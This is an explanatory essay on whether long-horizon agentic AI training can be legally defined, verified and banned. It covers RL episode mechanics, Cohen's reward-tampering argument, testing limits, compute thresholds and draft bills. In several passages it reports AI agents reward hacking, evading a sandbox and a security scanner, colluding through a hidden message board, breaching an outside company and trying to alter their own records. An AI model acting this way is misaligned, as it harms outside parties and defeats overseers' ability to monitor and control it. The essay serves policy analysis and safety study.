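# Can Training for Long-Horizon Autonomous Agency Be Legally Defined and Verified?

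## What is long-horizon agentic training?

Long-horizon agentic training teaches an AI model to pursue a goal through a long series of actions. The model works on a task with real tools, such as fixing a bug in a program on its own computer. Software scores the result, and training code adjusts the model to make the behavior that led to good scores more likely. Companies that build coding assistants and other AI agents now use this method routinely. Some researchers want governments to ban it while leaving other advanced AI legal, because they expect systems that plan far ahead to be hard to correct or switch off. Such a ban would have to distinguish it from several other forms of training that use the same models and chips and much of the same code.

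### How developers make a model

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026, has 1.6 trillion of them. Training changes the weights a little at a time to improve some measure, and the stages of training differ mainly in which measure they improve.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text, and the training code adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Pro model was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. After pretraining, a model can plausibly continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks.

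Everything after pretraining is called post-training, and it often starts with imitation training, which developers call supervised fine-tuning. The arithmetic is nearly the same as in pretraining, but the model now learns to reproduce examples of good work, either single answers or records of whole working sessions. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats pretraining itself as imitation of the web. It also notes that imitation training is limited because good demonstrations are hard to get in sufficient numbers.

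Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts instead of demonstrations. Each attempt gets a score, called the reward, and the training code makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. In preference training, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward (some methods skip the second model and train on the comparisons directly). In mathematics, a simple program can compute the reward by checking the final answer, and in programming, developers run tests on the model's code.

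DeepSeek used all of these stages and added another. It first trained separate specialists for mathematics, coding, agent work and other fields, each by imitation and then by RL. It then merged more than ten of them into one model by distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. The student model wrote its own attempts, and at every token the training code pulled its probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. This step replaced the mixed RL stage that had ended DeepSeek's earlier pipeline. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international expert report of that name, the report's scientists attribute a growing share of the improvement in AI capabilities to post-training as a whole.

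### One episode, step by step

An episode is one attempt at a task during RL, from the first action to the final reward. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the service that supplies the computers for such episodes at Amazon, so *Sandman* describes the episodes in unusual detail.

The task consists of a written report of a software fault, the program's code as it stood at a fixed earlier date, and a set of tests. The service starts a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with the code already on it. The model reads the fault report and writes a command, such as one to list the files or run the program. Ordinary software executes the command and returns the output to the model as an observation. The model then writes another command or edits a file, and repeats this over many turns until it stops. The sandbox keeps files and running processes from one turn to the next, so each action changes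 the conditions for later ones. The record of these actions and observations is called the rollout. In the runs that Yan and colleagues sampled, the model was generating its next action for between 74% and 91% of the time a sandbox was running.

Once the model stops, the training program extracts the model's code changes, applies them to a clean copy in a second sandbox and runs the tests there. If the tests fail, the reward is zero. The program also leaves test-configuration files out of the changes, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. Bypassing the tests is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task.

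Amazon then updated the weights using a common method, group relative policy optimization, which compares several attempts at the same task, in this case eight. Suppose a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and three of the eight attempts pass. The average is 0.375, so each success is 0.625 above average and each failure is 0.375 below. After rescaling these differences, the training code raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the three successful attempts and lowers it for the other five. If all eight attempts pass, or all fail, the model learns nothing from the group. The method is crude because a pointless detour in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the edit that repaired the fault, and useless steps average out only over many attempts. Amazon's runs usually used four such groups per update and lasted 50 or 300 updates.

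RL on a single reply uses much of the same machinery, and the difference lies in what happens between the model's output and the score. Zhang and colleagues put it formally. For a single reply *a*, training maximises the expected reward,

J = E[ r(a) ],

and the episode ends as soon as the model has answered. For an agentic episode of T steps it maximises

J = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], summed from t = 0 to T − 1,

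where sₜ is the state of the environment at step t, aₜ the action, R the reward at that step and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. T is the horizon: how far ahead the consequences of an action count towards the reward. It equals 1 for the single reply and exceeds 1 for the agent. In a software task with tests only at the end, every term of the sum except the last is zero. Installing a missing library earns nothing by itself, but it makes a later success possible, and so the training reinforces it. A single reply leaves no room for that kind of preparation, because the environment never responds before the score arrives.

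The formula does not specify what counts as a step. Zhang and colleagues count a whole reply as one action, however long it is. Amazon's episodes had many actions, but most runs limited them to 16,384 tokens after the task description. A model reasoning through one hard mathematical problem can write more than that, so the problem can have a longer horizon than Amazon's episodes when steps are tokens, even though its horizon is 1 when steps are actions.

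### Process, model and system

Legislators could regulate the training process, the trained model or the deployed system, and it is easy to switch from one to another within a sentence.

Long-horizon agentic training is a process that takes place on particular chips over particular days, with particular tasks and rewards, and it leaves logs behind if the developer keeps them. The model is the file of weights that the process produces, and its training history need not match its abilities. In the case of DeepSeek-V4, the developer used reinforcement learning (RL) to train specialist models on agent tasks, then merged them into a final student model by distillation, which did not reward completed tasks. A ban on the process would cover the training of the specialists. A ban on models "trained by reinforcement learning" might or might not cover the student, depending on how a court read the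 words. The distinction between the two techniques is also less clear than it sounds. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that earlier work had often run this sort of distillation inside an RL framework, using the gap between teacher and student as the reward.

"The model" can also refer to several versions, because developers save snapshots during training and keep variants for internal use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, as well as the final snapshots that Anthropic used for most of its tests.

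The deployed system is the model together with everything around it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but differ in how strictly their safeguards block work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. For agents, the most important part around the model is the scaffold (or harness), ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and connects it to tools and memory. One well-known recipe, ReAct, alternates written reasoning with actions. Scaffolds matter a good deal in practice. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits its new model and an updated harness together with completing web tasks 1.9 times as fast as its previous product, without dividing the gain between them.

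Definitions of an agent usually concern this third level. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a research system as an agent if the system, not a human, selects the next action. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) goes further and groups models, agents and robots together as frontier AI, a category whose boundary shifts with tools, permissions and operating environment. That approach may suit rules about deployment, but it would be a poor basis for a rule about training, because connecting a tool to a finished model cannot change how the developer trained it. A scaffold can turn a model with no agentic training into an agent of sorts, and a model that has had months of agentic RL may be used only to answer one question at a time.

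### Six sample training runs

Any proposed wording needs cases to test it against. These six cover most of what a regulator would meet.

| Run | What the model does in training | What the training signal depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Predicts the next word of existing text | The word that really came next |
| B | Writes a single reply | Which replies people prefer |
| C | Reasons at length in writing about a mathematical problem, without tools | Whether the answer is correct |
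| D | Works for hours on a software task, with tools | Whether the finished software passes its tests |
| E | Reproduces recorded sessions of agent work | Closeness to the recorded actions |
| F | Operates one narrow system, such as a chess engine or a warehouse robot | Winning the game, or moving the goods |

All large language models undergo next-word pretraining (A). Preference training (B) remains common, though its form is changing. Anthropic still has workers choose between replies. DeepSeek no longer uses a separate model to predict human preferences. Instead, the model being trained evaluates attempts against written criteria, with only a small amount of human annotation. RL on mathematics (C) became standard after the reasoning models of 2024 and early 2025, and DeepSeek trains one of its specialist models this way.

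Software RL with tools, the core of run D, is now ordinary industrial practice. In two weeks of October 2026, Amazon's service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* that a single unit of DeepSeek's infrastructure handles about 3 million sandboxes a day, for training and evaluation together. The leading American companies publish less. OpenAI names reinforcement learning as one of three main investments behind GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's description of its training process gives little detail beyond "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning".

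Few training episodes seem to last for hours. In samples that Huang and colleagues took in early 2026, half of DeepSeek's sandboxes lasted less than about 17 minutes, and somewhat more than 1% lasted over three hours. Those figures include setup, testing and evaluation jobs, so they are only a rough guide to the length of a training episode. Still, they suggest that run D in its full form followed a common practice but with unusually long episodes for the time. Such long episodes are probably becoming more common. *Kimi K3* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, describes agentic RL with sandboxes that persist across interruptions and a context of up to a million tokens, about sixty times the token budget of most of Amazon's runs.

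Imitation of recorded agent sessions (E) is just as widespread, often as preparation for RL. *Kimi K2* (2025), on an earlier Moonshot model, describes a pipeline that generates demonstrations of tool use at scale, and *MLExpert* (2026) lists recent projects that train agents on recorded sessions alongside others that rely on outcome rewards. Lawyers have some reason to be suspicious of how developers select these sessions. For *OriGent* (2026), a project on hardware-engineering agents, the developers had an existing DeepSeek model attempt 8,861 tasks and collected 8,607 sessions that passed. After further filtering, they trained the new model on more than 436,000 recorded turns. This stage of training involved no reward, but the developers had excluded failed sessions, so success at the task still determined what the model imitated.

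Run F is the oldest of the six. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and researchers used RL to search for better neural-network designs. Ding and colleagues describe the design-search work as confined to limited search spaces where success could be checked automatically. The number of such runs each year is unknown. They matter here because a game of chess has dozens of moves and one reward at the end, so Zhang and colleagues' notation puts chess engines, which hardly anyone wants to ban, in the same category as software agents.

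The proposed prohibitions aim at run D, and they raise four questions:

- **Definition:** can a legal text cover long software RL and leave mathematics, chess and ordinary chatbots alone?
- **Verification:** could inspectors with access to the chips, the records or the finished model tell that a developer had broken the rule?
- **Avoidance:** could a developer keep to the wording and still obtain the same agent, by imitation, distillation or a clever scaffold?
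- **Substitutes:** how capable would the AI be that developers could still legally train?

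## Why single out this kind of training?

The case for banning long-horizon agentic training goes back largely to a three-page article in *Science*. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that governments should forbid developers to build one class of AI system because testing could not show whether such a system was safe. Michael Cohen, who studies the control of advanced agents at Berkeley, wrote the article with the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

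They call the class long-term planning agents, or LTPAs. An LTPA is an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy's podcast in October 2024 that long-horizon RL agents are the central example in current research. The definition also covers systems that plan by other methods.

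### The argument and the proposal

An RL agent receives its reward through some physical process, such as a person pressing a button or a program running tests and writing a number to a file. The agent can raise its reward by doing the task or by taking over that process. If people might withhold the reward, an agent that maximises it has a strong incentive to remove them from the process, provided it gets the opportunity. Cohen further argues that an agent that already controls its reward can do better only by making an interruption less likely. Since that likelihood never falls to zero, more energy and more control over its surroundings always help a little. He concludes that reward tampering could threaten human survival.

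A toy calculation shows where the horizon comes in. Suppose honest work earns *r* per step on average, out of a maximum of 1. Seizing control of the reward takes *k* steps, earns nothing in the meantime and succeeds with probability *p*. Success then pays 1 per step, and failure pays nothing. Over a horizon of *T* steps, seizing control is the better bet when

p (T − k) > r T.

Let *r* be 0.5 and *k* be 8. With a horizon of 10 steps, even guaranteed success would yield only 2, against 5 for honest work. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, a chance of success slightly above 50% is enough. Lengthening the horizon further changes almost nothing, because the required probability approaches *r*. Beyond that, the result depends on how capable the agent is and how well it can do honestly. If the task is impossible, *r* is zero, and any chance of success is enough as long as the horizon is longer than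 *k*.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the incentive applies to LTPAs in general, not only to RL agents, and that tests of a sufficiently capable LTPA would probably not reveal it. They therefore propose that developers not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs, and that governments stringently control the resources needed to build them. Their plan includes mandatory reporting and production controls. For a present-day agent, these resources would presumably include chips and a pretrained model.

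On the podcast, Cohen said the core of the legal approach is to write the definition into law, choose proxies for capability, and prohibit systems above the threshold. He would relax the rule once researchers could show that a given design was safe. He accepts that the rule would also prohibit harmless systems, since some LTPAs would in theory be "magnificent", but he says nobody knows how to build those on purpose.

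Cohen thinks imitation is different, and that is the main reason for leaving ordinary language modelling legal. A model that predicts human text may need more intelligence than the writer had, because it has to work out who might be writing and why. But if it imitates well, its text advances any particular goal about as effectively as the human's would have. Cohen would be glad to see imitators of humans supervising other imitators, which he compares to an organisation of people. He does not trust RL agents to supervise each other, because one could seize control and set every agent's reward to the maximum. He concedes that further training might redirect an imitator's unused ability towards another objective. Bengio has since worked on his own non-agentic design.

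### Does training produce agents that pursue reward?

The incentive is a fact about what would maximise reward, and a trained model may or may not act on it. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) sets out the conditions under which it would. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do. It must seek information whenever the information is worth the reward given up to get it, and experimenting with its own inputs must not sacrifice much reward. It must not rule out in advance that tampering with the reward process would bring high reward.

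That last condition matters most. People give a reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory, and the agent must infer what. In ordinary experience the good outcome and the reward arrive together, so the agent can conclude that people were pleased by the reward signal itself, and no observation can refute this. An agent that keeps both hypotheses open has a reason to test them by obtaining the signal without the outcome.

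In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the host raises the common objection that trained models need not pursue reward at all. The mathematics of RL doesn't require the finished model to have any concept of reward. A coding model might instead aim to produce working software or to pass tests, or it might have no stable aim.

Cohen argues that an agent with an open mind about which states bring reward will earn more reward in a complicated world, so strong training should favour such agents. This is plausible for very strong training, but the argument doesn't establish how strong the training must be. In 2024 he described chatbots as technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones that owed most of their ability to imitating text. Agentic RL is now routine, so his argument applies to more systems than when he made it.

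### How far ahead does a trained model plan?

Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, doubts that current methods produce the long-range ambitions on which the argument depends. Speaking for himself, he told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that developers could easily make a model deceptive by accident, but that they will not run RL over year-long episodes. He guessed that episodes would last "a week or a month at most". (The show notes by Wiblin, his interviewer, shorten this to a week at most, for now.) Shah expects such a model to learn to cheat in whatever way raises its score by the end of the week, and he thinks taking over the world is a poor way to do that. He allows that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and he considers the risk plausible enough to work on, though he does not expect it by default.

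In the terms of the toy calculation, Shah argues that *T* is small compared with the *k* of any attempt at world domination. That seems right for a horizon of a week, but it is much less reassuring about smaller targets, since a capable agent might take over a grading program in an hour.

The following month OpenAI described an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods, the same one that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the actions of such models may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks". This does not strictly conflict with Shah's figure, though people have set the two against each other. Shah was talking about the length of training episodes, and OpenAI about the length of work in use. OpenAI did not state how long its episodes were. A developer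 can leave a model running for longer than any episode it was trained on, in which case Shah's prediction depends on how the learned behaviour generalises.

The failures OpenAI reports are also more ordinary than a plan spanning weeks. In one case, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging tool, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for submissions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. Forgetting a rule is a hazard of long runs, but the agent Cohen describes would remember the rule and plan around it.

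Osogami (2025), in *Position*, has similar fears about extinction but proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. This would cover a model that runs for weeks, however its developer had trained it, but would not regulate the training itself.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about whether AI systems would fake good behaviour, distinguishes two things that "long-horizon" can refer to. The first is the length of the episode, which he defines as the period over which training actually pushes the model to take account of consequences. If that period is ten minutes, training would never correct a model for ignoring everything that happens afterwards. The second is how far into the future the trained model's goal extends, which can be past the end of the episode.

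Carlsmith's example is a model trained to collect gold coins. A model that tries to collect as many as possible within ten minutes will score well, but one that tries to collect as many as possible over all time may score just as well, or even better if its unlimited goal is simpler and leaves it more capacity for finding coins. Developers might also deliberately use short-term feedback to produce a model that pursues long-term goals.

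So a cap on episode length would remove the direct pressure towards long-range planning but could not guarantee short-range goals. Conversely, training on week-long episodes need not produce goals that extend beyond a week. The cap still has one practical advantage, because developers choose the length of an episode and can record it, whereas nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights how far ahead its goals extend.

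Cohen has proposed an RL agent with short-sighted goals, and he thinks it needs much more than a short episode. The agent works in a sealed room and tries to maximize only the reward in the current episode. To leave, a person inside has to press a button that ends the episode before the door opens, so nothing the agent does can affect the outside world in time to change its reward. He thinks developers could build this, though it would be less convenient because the agent could not deal with the economy at high frequency. A coding agent with a ten-minute episode and an internet connection has a short horizon but is not isolated from the outside world.

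### Could testing settle the matter?

If tests could pick out the dangerous agents, a government could license the others and would not need a ban. Cohen doubts that they can, because to find out whether an agent would escape, testers must either give it the chance or make it believe that it has one. If the chance is real, the agent may escape. If it is fake, the test works only when the agent is fooled, and an agent that recognises the test has every reason to behave well until its release. Cohen argues that even hundreds of papers showing that agents can be fooled would be irrelevant to the first system that recognised a test.

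Shah agrees that safety methods must carry over from systems too weak to seize power to systems that could, and that a model might behave well until it became that capable. But he expects many of the difficulties, such as overseeing work that people cannot easily check, to appear early enough for researchers to make progress on them. He also gives little weight to the good behaviour of current models, because they do not yet pose those difficulties. The disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from weaker systems, and it is hard to see what experiment on a weaker system would resolve it.

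OpenAI's experience with its long-running model fits either view. During limited internal use, staff noticed new failures that the existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. When it replayed earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. That is roughly the process Shah hopes for. But the model had not hidden what it was doing. In one case it split a login token into two pieces to get it past a security scanner, and said so in its comments to the user. The old tests failed because they did not resemble long tasks, and developers can fix that. An agent that concealed its intentions in tests could also conceal them in a limited release.

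### The Hugging Face breach

Some of the best evidence on all of these points comes from an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, with a test named ExploitGym. It had disabled some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it relied on sandboxes to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents got out through a shared service that supplied software packages. They found login credentials that others had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI apparently did not know until then that its agents had attacked an outside company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). It made the connection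 on 20 July, and legislative bills followed.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside researchers, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary under the same title, attributes roughly 5% of it to the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

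This is close to what Cohen and colleagues had predicted from theory. The agents left the assigned task and tried to interfere with its scoring by swapping the programs they were supposed to attack for easier ones, manipulating the scorer, and altering the records of their own actions. Strictly speaking, there was no reward to seize, because this was an evaluation and not a training run, so the behaviour must have carried over from training or arisen during the evaluation.

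The findings on concealment are milder. Agents made one command look like another in about 7% of the transcripts, but these were small trials and easy to spot. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. OpenAI adds that the agents wrote openly about their attempts in their reasoning, and that none of the attempts it observed to falsify tool records changed the logs its monitors see. An overseer who read the reasoning in time could have caught them. The breach does extend Cohen's point about testing in an awkward way, because the agents escaped from the test itself.

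Two facts suggest that long work makes the problem worse, though they don't show that long training episodes caused it. OpenAI found that agents became more likely to use the message board when it let them reason more, and it let some reason far more than its public products do. The model trained for persistence also did most of the damage.

The impossible tasks look like a more direct cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. These tasks match the case in the toy calculation where *r* is zero. Honest work gained the agents nothing, so even a slim chance of fooling the scorer was worth pursuing, and the horizon only had to be long enough for the attempt.

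Training had taught similar habits. OpenAI describes one agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into where the original was stored, copied the answer and received a positive reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp through an interface that didn't allow it. It gained full control of its machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. The first kind of cheating became more frequent during the training runs behind the incident, and in one run the agent also probed the surrounding infrastructure more often. OpenAI does not say how long these episodes lasted, but it isn't clear that either trick requires days. It also says that reward hacking occurs in all current frontier language models.

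Some agents took part in experiments that risked failing their own task in order to gather information for the others, which fits poorly with the picture of agents that each maximise their own score. This may be partly because they had little to lose. Several had seen an answer obtained by cheating and expected the scorer to disqualify them. OpenAI offers another possible cause, at least for the message-passing. It had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes that the habit of cooperating spread to unofficial channels. That would mean the models had learned a disposition that extends beyond the agent's own reward, which Shah's prediction does not cover. But the agents were still aiming for passing scores on that week's test, and activity on the board fell sharply by the end of 13 July, after many of the runs had ended.

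The figures in OpenAI's report show results for different working times during the evaluation, not for different lengths of training episode. To isolate the effect of episode length, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same tasks with tools, cap the episodes at a different length for each copy, and then give both copies impossible tasks. Until someone runs that experiment, the incident is stronger evidence against rewarding agents for results in an environment they can tamper with than against long episodes themselves. A ban that counted only hours would allow the training of a software agent with a twenty-minute limit, even though that agent has a package service to break into and a mathematics model that reasons for hours without tools (run C) does not.

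## What legal form could the prohibition take?

A legislature could define a ban by what a system can do, how independently it can work, how much computation went into training it, which training methods its developer used, or how people use it afterwards. Lawmakers and researchers have drafted proposals of each kind. Most were aiming at superintelligence (hypothetical AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work) rather than long-horizon agentic training, but their drafts still show how each kind of wording would treat such training.

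### Banning a capability

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September (H.R. 10538 in the House). The Hugging Face breach was one of their reasons. In their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), they quote messages that OpenAI's agents sent each other and complain that the company took nearly two weeks to notice.

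Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers any system whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to reach that level. The second covers systems with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Neither definition depends on how the system was trained.

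The wording seems to have narrowed before the bill was introduced. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, which is a harder test to meet than matching human performance in a broad range. The change could affect products already on sale. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. A prosecutor could have made a case against Astra under the earlier wording, but under the later wording the case would depend on whether "human" means an average adult or a specialist, and on how one counts domains.

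A capability ban also takes effect late, because developers learn what a model can do by testing it after training. A training run can therefore produce an illegal system before anyone knows it. The sponsors seem to expect this, since their new agency would "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". But a system that could disempower humanity might be hard to destroy, and if Cohen and colleagues are right about testing, the tests might also fail to identify it.

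Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for. Taken literally, the deception criterion would cover almost any chatbot, because a model that can write fiction can also write a lie. A coding agent that edits its own scaffold is arguably modifying its own functions. Unless the law sets thresholds for deception and self-modification, a regulator will have to set them, and the precursors will be no easier to apply than the definition of superintelligence.

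Britain has a bill of its own to ban superintelligent AI, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

### Putting autonomy in the definition

An earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), comes closer to describing a long-horizon agent. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It defines superintelligence as AI that has three characteristics or could easily be modified to have them. First, the AI must let a machine or program work "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time" towards broad objectives, in settings that nobody has narrowly defined beforehand. Second, it must match or exceed people across most domains. Third, it must potentially be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

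The clause on autonomy fairly describes what run D (hours of software work with tools) is meant to produce, but each part is a matter of degree. A "long stretch" might be twenty minutes or three weeks. Fixing one bug is a narrow objective and improving a whole program is probably a broad one, yet the same training can teach both. The clause also covers what the AI enables other software to do, so a model with no agentic training could satisfy it with a good enough scaffold. The full definition could also exclude a model that had months of agentic RL but was poor at modifying itself.

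S. 2938 defines superintelligence but does not ban it, so no one would go to prison under the bill for building it. The definition affects only the advice the Department of Energy would give Congress, including options for government control up to nationalisation. The bill's binding duties apply to developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, who would have to join a federal testing programme and hand over code, data, weights and "detailed information regarding the training" on request. A developer that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day and could not deploy the system.

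The bill would leave developers free to choose their training method but would entitle the government to find out what it was. This would be useful because any later ban on a method would need the same records. However, the rule on deployment would not have covered the internal research model responsible for most of the July breach, because to "deploy" means to give access outside the developer's custody. OpenAI might still have had to give the government information about the model if it was large enough and a court agreed that an internal model was meant for use in commerce.

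The bill was still with the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026, when committee member Marsha Blackburn became a cosponsor. The blog post *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggests that her support might be enough to get it considered, but opposition from the AI industry might stop it.

### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It has become the standard legal measure of an AI system's size, although laws and bills attach different consequences to it. S. 2938 would require testing for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Stan reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. Any company building such systems would then need a charter.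 The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as testing and incident reporting, but the developer can contest the presumption.

A common approximation shows how far apart these numbers are. Pretraining takes about six operations per weight per token, so

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights in use for each token and D the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion active weights and 20 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about an eighth of the S. 2938 threshold but slightly more than the other two.

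Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before the run starts, and an inspector can check the estimate against the number of chips and the hours they ran. S. 2938 counts "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not avoid the threshold by switching from one type to the other. But the total does not show what the operations were for. The model in the example crosses the European threshold during pretraining, before its developer has chosen between a chatbot and an agent. Whether agentic RL alone uses enough compute to trigger a threshold is a matter for chip monitoring.

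Thresholds also go out of date. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, the requirement would fall by a factor of 128 over the seven-year life of the S. 2938 testing programme. A model that took 10²⁶ operations at the start would take less than 10²⁴ at the end. The real rate is uncertain. The bill would have the Energy Department propose strategies that account for "ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency".

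Sanders has proposed a blunter limit on inputs. His bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), S. 4214, would stop construction until Congress passes protections against the dangers of AI. Compliance would be very easy to inspect because data centres are large buildings, but the ban would not restrict training in existing ones.

### Listing the permitted methods

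To stop one kind of training, the law or its regulator eventually has to name training methods. It can list the prohibited methods and allow all others, or list the approved methods and prohibit all others.

The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, takes the second approach in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty aims to hold off superintelligence "until such a time as it can be developed safely". It would reportedly ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ and limit them to approved methods, and leave smaller runs largely unrestricted. The model in the example above would exceed the upper limit twelvefold, so the treaty would forbid it whether or not it was trained as an agent. The list of approved methods would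 apply to much smaller models.

Drug law shows how developers could evade a list of prohibited training methods. When governments ban particular molecules, chemists alter them slightly and sell the new versions until officials ban those too. In 1986 the US Congress responded with a law against substances "substantially similar" to listed ones, which left courts to argue about what "similar" means. The problem would be worse for AI training, because changing a training program takes much less work than designing a molecule. DeepSeek has already replaced its mixed RL stage with distillation from specialist models, even though no ban required it to.

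An approved list reverses the default, as medicines regulation does. A new method is illegal until a regulator has examined it, so any doubt counts against the developer. Suppose the list contained next-word prediction, preference training on single replies, and RL on mathematics without tools. Runs A, B and C would be legal, and run D would not. A small chess engine (run F) might stay under the lower compute threshold, but a large model for warehouse robots would need its own entry on the list.

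The entries on an approved list would still have to be precise. If the list simply contained "reinforcement learning", it would allow run D. Listing "imitation of recorded examples" would allow run E, including the OriGent recipe, in which developers kept only the agent sessions that had succeeded. An approved list therefore still requires a definition of agentic training, but when that definition is unclear, the developer has to ask before training, and the regulator can refuse. The list would also delay harmless methods, in a field where developers change their recipes every few months.

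### Limiting use instead of training

Governments could also leave training unregulated and restrict how long an agent may work without a person approving its next step. Osogami's proposal to regulate the sequences of actions that an agent carries out autonomously is similar. An enforceable version might set a maximum number of actions or hours.

The EU AI Act offers a model for the prohibition's form, but not its content. It prohibits "placing on the market, putting into service, or using" AI systems for certain practices, including social scoring and some kinds of manipulation and biometric surveillance. None of the banned practices involves a system working autonomously for a long time.

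A limit on use would cover a model that became an agent through its scaffold. Operators keep logs of what their agents do, so inspectors would often have records to check. But the agent's abilities remain in the weights, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the limit. A rule for customers also would not have applied to the Hugging Face agents, which were taking part in their developer's own test. And approval can become a formality if an agent requests it four hundred times a day.

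To see how these forms treat agentic training, suppose two developers start from the example's pretrained model, which used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. One adds RL on mathematics without tools, and the other adds RL on long software tasks. Neither brings the total above 10²⁶ operations.

| Rule | With mathematics RL (run C) | With long software RL (run D) |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence | Illegal if the result is too capable | Illegal if the result is too capable |
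| Sanders–Casar pause at 10²⁵ | Paused | Paused |
| S. 2938 testing duty at 10²⁶ | No duty | No duty |
| MIRI draft, limit at 10²⁴ | Illegal | Illegal |
| Approved-methods list, for a smaller model | Legal if listed | Legal if listed |
| Limit on autonomous use | Legal to train | Legal to train |

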